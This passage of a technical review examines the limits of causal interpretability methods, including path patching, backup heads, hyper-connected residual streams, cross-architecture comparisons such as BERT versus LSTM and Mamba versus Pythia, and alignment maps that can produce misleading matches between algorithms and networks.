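The problem may not appear in simple test networks, so a patching method that succeeds on them may still fail on a trained model. Researchers often check these methods on transformers made by Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a network's weights, because the right answer is then known. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component and input pair they tested. Tracr gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects usually add up.

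### Path patching

An earlier response to the bypass was to patch routes instead of components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small identifies names. To measure the direct influence of one head on a later component, they used the following approach:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a prompt with three unrelated names, and store the activations.
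2. Run it on the original prompt again, but give the head its output from the other prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record what the later component now receives.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only that component's input, and let the rest of the network respond.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found the three name mover heads, which directly raised the score of the correct name, and then four heads that changed where the name movers attended. Their final circuit had 26 heads and reached 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

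Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the input. Suppose a network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

There are four paths from x to y, and so four copies of x:

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

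A researcher can now change x₃ without changing the other three. In the rewritten network, f₀ sends one value to f₁ and another directly to the output, as a recanting witness would.

Path patching separates the paths but doesn't remove the interaction between them. For example, suppose two residual blocks compute f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², and the input changes from 1 to 2. Originally, f₁ receives 1 + 2 = 3, so the output is 3 + 3² = 12. Changing only the input that reaches f₁ through f₀ raises the output by 16, and changing only the input that reaches f₁ directly raises it by 7. Changing both raises it by 27, which is 4 more than the sum of the separate effects. Neither path alone accounts for the extra 4, because f₁ squares their total.

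Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test an explanation of induction, the two-step lookup that helps a model continue a repeated phrase. In the simplest version, the second-layer heads read the token they copy directly from the residual stream, unchanged by any first-layer head. The researchers scored explanations on a scale where 0 means no better than assuming the second-layer heads don't matter and 100 means a perfect match on every example. The simplest account of what gets copied scored 64.1 per cent. Adding the paths on which first-layer heads process the same token raised the score to 86.2 per cent. The second-layer heads therefore received information about one token by several routes, which would be hard to discover by patching whole components.

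### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues also removed all three name movers together, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers selected the eight with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, had produced the backups, but they did not test this.

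For a backup that is idle in the clean run, neither noising nor ordinary ablation shows its importance. In the max(b, m) example, removing m while b is 1 has no effect, just like removing an irrelevant component. The difference appears only when b is 0. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a search method:

backup score = size of a head's ablation effect after removing the main heads − size of its effect before

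An idle backup head scores well because its effect grows between the two conditions. A head scores zero if it is irrelevant or if it matters equally in both.

On the name task, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. To check whether any disruption of similar size would do as well, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, and the figure fell to about 40 per cent. A score designed for this task, which measures how much more each head favours the right name after the removal, did slightly better, at 97.1 per cent. But it requires knowing which answers to compare, whereas their method needs only the list of main heads.

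Some apparent compensation requires no backup, because transformers rescale the stream before later layers read it. Removing one component can therefore make the others' contributions larger. For example, rescaling the stream (3, 4), which has length 5, to length 1 turns the second number into 0.8. Without the component that supplied the 3, the second number becomes 1. Gong and colleagues found that freezing the rescaling made the real backups easier to identify.

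The interaction for a single head does not reliably identify backups either. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three backup heads had negative interactions, as max(b, m) does, but removing the name movers hardly changed their noising effects. Another head, L10H2, had an interaction of only −0.07, yet its noising effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. A head's interaction combines its relationships with everything on the bypass, so researchers still have to remove heads together to find out which ones replace one another.

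Groups of heads can also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

### Reporting the interaction instead of removing it

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction, because attempts to remove it cause other mistakes. Using only the denoising effect avoids the interaction as they define it, but hides heads such as L5H5 whose effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Making the corrupted input differ as little as possible, as is usually advised, also shrinks the interaction. But when the names swap places, both prompts contain a repeated name, so heads that detect the repetition differ less between the prompts, and all four of the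 circuit's induction heads drop out of the top 26.

They also argue that the interaction is informative, as it is in epidemiology. They cite a study in which alcohol appeared to raise the risk of a stomach infection for younger people and lower it for older ones. An average over both groups would hide this difference. Similarly, a large interaction in a network is a sign that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components.

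The interaction is easy to measure for a single component but harder to interpret. Measuring it takes only the four runs above and no new access. In the name circuit, heads with the same role mostly had interactions with the same sign, but other researchers had already worked out those roles by removing groups of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that if a function is spread across many components, the interactions will mix several relationships.

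This repair supports the causal-theory explanation more than the access explanation. Researchers could already perform every patch involved, and the definitions that explain why the results disagree came from causal inference.

Interactions between particular components can also be small. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested whether changing one of the heads that steer a name mover alters the name mover's effect. They used the same four-run formula, with the steering head in place of the whole bypass, and set the name mover's output directly. In a typical experiment, the name mover's effect changed by 2.62 per cent of its usual size, although the largest change for a single combination of values was typically 17.4 per cent. A replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, also found small changes. Its comparison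 with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads' interactions were too close to numerical error.

This does not contradict the interaction of −2.281 for L9H9, which came from changing everything that bypasses the head. By setting the name mover's output, Kadu and colleagues also excluded the steering heads' main known effect, which is to change what the name movers copy.

They showed mathematically why patching components separately reveals little about their combined effects. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in two components, and the second depends linearly on the first. The polynomial has ten coefficients, but patching one component at a time can determine at most seven independent combinations of them. With five components, there are 56 coefficients, and patching can determine at most 16 independent combinations.

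### Several parallel streams

Some recent transformers have several residual streams side by side, usually no more than four. As *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) explains, this widens the stream at little extra cost, because the attention and MLP layers still process vectors of the original size. These designs, known as hyper-connections, update the streams as follows:

new streams = H × old streams + w × F(r × old streams)

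The weights r combine the streams into one input for the layer F, and the weights w distribute the layer's output among the streams. The matrix H mixes the existing streams with one another. With a single stream and r, w and H all set to 1, the update reduces to the ordinary x + F(x).

Subtracting an earlier layer's contribution now takes more work. Suppose there are two streams, and a layer adds its output v to the first and 0.5v to the second. In the next layer, the mixing matrix H gives each stream 90 per cent of its own content and 10 per cent of the other's. The contributions become 0.95v and 0.55v, so subtracting the original amounts would leave an error. To patch a link across many layers, a researcher has to apply every mixing matrix between the two layers.

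The mixing can also change during the experiment. *GHC* (2026) describes versions in which the model computes H, w and r from the current contents of the streams. A patch may then alter how later layers mix the streams, much as it can change the routing in a mixture-of-experts model.

*Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by storing the mixing matrices from a normal run and holding them fixed during ablations. This keeps the mixing linear but leaves out any effect a stream normally has by changing how the streams are mixed. Running each experiment with and without fixed matrices would separate that effect from the rest.

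They trained a model with 781 million weights and four residual streams. Each row and each column of its mixing matrices sums to one. They set two streams to zero in one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. The table gives averages over layers.

| Streams set to zero | Repaired by restoring the first | Repaired by restoring the second |
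|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Peng and colleagues concluded that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant because restoring either repairs most of the damage, but this could happen without redundancy. They measured damage by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change. If two streams made equal contributions that simply added up, removing both would do about four times as much damage as removing one, so restoring either would repair about 75 per cent of it.

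The differences within pairs are more informative. Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar activations but were not interchangeable, since restoring stream 3 repaired about 16 percentage points more of the damage than restoring stream 1. However, all of these ablations used zeros, which may have put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. The model also passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 prompts, too few for a standard factual-recall experiment.

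Other designs may be easier to patch. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams for different objectives, which could give each a clearer role to test. *GHC* also describes a variant in which H leaves every stream unchanged. A layer's contribution to each stream then stays the same until a later layer reads it, so researchers can again remove it by ordinary subtraction. But each layer still reads a combination of all the streams, so when a researcher patches only one, information can still reach later layers through the others.

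## Does a causal result mean the same thing in another architecture?

An indirect effect is the same kind of quantity in every architecture, but researchers usually want to conclude more than its size, for example that two networks solve a task in the same way, or that one has learned a structure the other lacks. Such conclusions require the strongest grade of portability. Causal theory defines what a researcher has measured in each network, but this isn't enough to establish how the network works, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements.

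### One test on BERT and an LSTM

In a 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues ran the same causal test on a transformer and a recurrent network. The networks' task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm produced the labels by relating matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. The researchers tested whether the networks had learned these steps.

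| | BERT (transformer) | Bidirectional LSTM (recurrent) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Already trained on ordinary text | Random weights |
| Accuracy on training examples | 99.99% | 99.42% |
| Accuracy on new examples | 88.50% | 46.32% |
| Places searched for each step | The words involved, plus the markers around the sentences | The words involved |

For each step of the algorithm, such as relating the objects of the two sentences, the researchers took 1,000 examples and ran interchange interventions on all one million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest group of examples within which the network's answer after every swap matched the algorithm's. The group had to include at least one swap that should change the answer, so a network whose answer never changed couldn't pass. For almost every step, they found a substantial group in BERT and a much smaller one in the LSTM. They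 concluded that BERT had partly learned the algorithm's structure and that the LSTM had not.

The researchers used only examples that the network had labelled correctly, so the gap in accuracy does not directly distort this comparison. But a network can label an example correctly without following the algorithm's steps. On new examples, the LSTM scored below the 54 per cent achieved by a simple model that ignores word order. A swap also creates a combination of parts that may not have occurred in training, so a network that generalises badly is likely to fail the test. The LSTM's low accuracy and its failed swaps are therefore not independent findings. This is compatible with Geiger and colleagues' view that BERT does well on new examples because it has learned the structure.

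The comparison can't show that architecture made the difference. BERT was pretrained on a great deal of text, and the researchers searched more places in it, which gave it more chances to pass. Both networks were also trained on labelled pairs of phrases, which are the algorithm's intermediate steps, and BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5 per cent without them, so the training examples mattered too. A fairer test of architecture would use a recurrent network with similar pretraining and accuracy.

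The negative result for the LSTM is also weaker evidence than the positive result for BERT, because each swap replaced the activations at only one token in one layer. If the LSTM spread the relation between two phrases over several tokens, single-token swaps would have missed it.

### Features and circuits in Mamba and a transformer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared two better-matched models, a Mamba model with 130 million weights and a Pythia transformer with 160 million, both trained on the same text. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, here 24,576 per layer. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens.

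| What they compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Features of two Pythia models with different random starting weights | 0.725 |
| Two sets of features from the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Individual neurons of Pythia and Mamba | 0.291 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.044 more than changing the random starting weights did. In a randomised comparison, the average would exceed 0.196 less than 1 per cent of the time, so searching so many features doesn't explain the similarity. However, nobody intervened on these features, so the correlations show that the two models respond to the same words but don't show whether they use the features in the same way. The closest matches were mostly features that respond to a single token, which many networks might learn from the same text.

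Their conclusions about circuits do rest on interventions. They used path patching to study induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in the text meets "A" again and predicts "B". The corrupted prompt had a different token in place of B. The 2024 version of the paper gives the detailed results:

- Patching the state in layer 17 just before the second A lowered the raw score for B by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on how far apart the two As were. The same patch in layer 20 lowered it by 0.7 to 2.0.
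- Within layer 17, patching the input to the state one token after B lowered the score by 9.1 to 16.8. At B itself, the effect was at most 0.01.
- Patching what the convolution receives from A or from B also lowered the score sharply, so the convolution brings the two together one token after B.

This delay agrees with what Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found for names and what Arora and colleagues found for their memory task. A researcher who expected Mamba to combine the pair at B, as a transformer does, could patch the input to the state there, measure almost no effect and wrongly conclude that Mamba has no induction circuit.

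Wang, Ge and colleagues also conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. Interventions only partly support this conclusion. The researchers compared the overall shape of their Mamba circuit with that of a transformer circuit known from earlier research, and they acknowledge that they have no numerical measure of how similar the two are.

### Disabling the transistors of a microprocessor

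Ablation can mislead even when researchers know exactly how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated a 1970s processor running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential to only one game. Disabling one of these might stop Donkey Kong from starting while the other two games still ran.

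Each ablation correctly showed that a game needed a transistor. But transistors in a processor do small pieces of general work, such as part of an addition, and the three games happen to rely on different pieces. Calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would mistake the game for the transistors' function, an error that testing many more programs would probably expose.

The ablations needed only a simulator in which the researchers could change any part, as the access explanation predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites this study among works arguing that even unlimited access to a brain would leave scientists far from understanding it. The paper points out that researchers who study neural networks often have that kind of access already.

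### Many explanations of one small network

A careful researcher would test a complete algorithm, not just ablate single components. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether only one explanation can pass such tests. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

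Several algorithms can compute this function. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same output, but their intermediate results can differ. When both inputs are 1, both of the first algorithm's checks succeed and both of the second's fail.

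Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the trained network. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to groups of neurons. The researchers also searched in the other direction, starting from parts of the network, and found 85 that could each compute the function alone. These parts had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

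The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match.

These networks are tiny, and large models may differ. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models do many things at once, so they might have fewer too. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

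More than one algorithm can pass the same causal test in a network, which makes architectures harder to compare. If one algorithm passes in a transformer and another passes in Mamba, the two models may still work in the same way, because each algorithm might pass in both. If the same algorithm passes in both models, they may still work differently, because another algorithm might fit only one of them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can also be several ways to align the same two causal models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not always reveal where a network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

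### When the map does the computing

A variable in an algorithm need not correspond to particular neurons. Researchers therefore often use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns an activation into a new set of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between two runs and convert the result back into an activation. A more flexible map can find variables that a network stores in more complicated ways, but it can also compute steps of the algorithm that the network itself doesn't compute.

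Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of how recoding one algorithm's variables can turn it into another algorithm. The first algorithm takes four binary digits, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs whether the two results agree. For 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 0. The second algorithm checks the first pair, then computes the final answer from all four digits in one step, without comparing the last two separately. But the first result and the final answer together determine whether the last pair matches, so the second algorithm's variables can be recoded to give the first algorithm.

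Philosophers faced this problem long before modern neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that, according to early accounts, a physical system runs an algorithm if some mapping links the system's states to the algorithm's. A series of "triviality arguments" then persuaded many philosophers that this standard was too easy to meet.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a modern version. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

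- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The second assumption makes this possible. If no two inputs share an activation, the map can identify both inputs in a swap. It can then convert the swapped numbers into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. In the earlier example of adding three numbers, such a map could make the network output 12 after the swap even if the network never adds the first two numbers separately.

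The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used Pythia models of 31 to 410 million weights and the task of identifying the missing name. With their most flexible maps, which were themselves neural networks, even Pythia models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy.

This objection applies when a claim about an algorithm depends on a learned map. Ordinary activation patching copies an activation unchanged, so there is no learned map that could produce the effect. In Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias, for example, a network with random weights showed almost no effect.

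### Restricting the maps

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which can rotate, stretch and combine the numbers in an activation but can't look up the right answer for each input. In the name task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the largest Pythia model was fully trained, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress. But restricting the maps this way assumes that networks store variables linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always.

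Several of the same researchers later found that linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". No competent English model should follow this rule, but they found a linear map that made a one-billion-parameter Pythia model appear to follow it.

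A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. Let n control the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1, and the network never uses g to set n. Now define a new variable:

v = n − g

For "the man", v is −1 − (−1) = 0. The researcher keeps v at 0 and replaces g with its value for "the woman", which is 1. Converting back gives n = v + g = 1, and the verb becomes "are". The map created the link between gender and the verb that the swap seems to show.

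Penalising unnatural activations, as Grant and colleagues propose, might not prevent this, because a feminine plural subject could produce the same activation. Restricting the maps further may not be enough either, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar result, under stricter conditions, for maps that only rotate the activation.

The rule about gender and verbs is implausible, but the same thing can happen with a plausible hypothesis. When Llama 3.1, a transformer with 8 billion weights, adds 27 and 64, it might store the fact that 7 + 4 carries a one. Replacing that value with the one from 18 + 11, which carries nothing, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a linear map that produced such changes. They then removed the two directions it used, and accuracy on ordinary additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that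 the model hardly needed those directions, even though they could control its answer. It isn't proof, because other components may have compensated for the loss.

### New inputs and stated assumptions

Testing the map on new inputs is another safeguard. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested maps on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best setting for deciding which maps to allow.

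The new inputs have to differ from the training examples in a relevant way. The maps for random networks had passed tests on new sentences that used familiar names. The map linking gender to verbs also worked on sentences held back from training, because the same two directions were available in those sentences. Testing on new inputs can show that a map has memorised its examples, but it is less useful for detecting a map that exploits a regular feature of the network.

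Researchers can also make their conclusion conditional on an assumption about how a network stores information. For example, they might report that an algorithm matches a network if the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest using linear maps where there is good reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they think researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

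This assumption is especially important when comparing architectures. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite, as part of the evidence against purely linear storage, a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly. Suppose a transformer stores a variable linearly and a recurrent network stores it non-linearly. A test with linear maps would find the algorithm only in the transformer, even if both networks used it. Running the test on both networks with several kinds of map would show whether the difference depends on the choice of map.

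### A defined quantity without a unique explanation

Causal theory gives researchers a quantity with the same definition in every architecture, and a way to reject explanations. If the network's output after an activation swap differs from the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, the algorithm does not describe the network under the proposed alignment. But more than one algorithm can pass this test, and the theory gives researchers no way to choose between them.

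Whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Any explanation that lets someone reliably predict or control a network's behaviour may be enough if that is their only goal. But the claim that a transformer and a state space model share a mechanism depends on which explanation is right for each network.

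To support such a claim, researchers would have to test the same proposed steps in both networks, using the same kinds of map and new kinds of input, and show that rival algorithms fail. The study of BERT and the LSTM tested the same steps in both, but the networks were trained very differently. The study of Pythia and Mamba used models trained on the same text, but compared only the general shape of their circuits.
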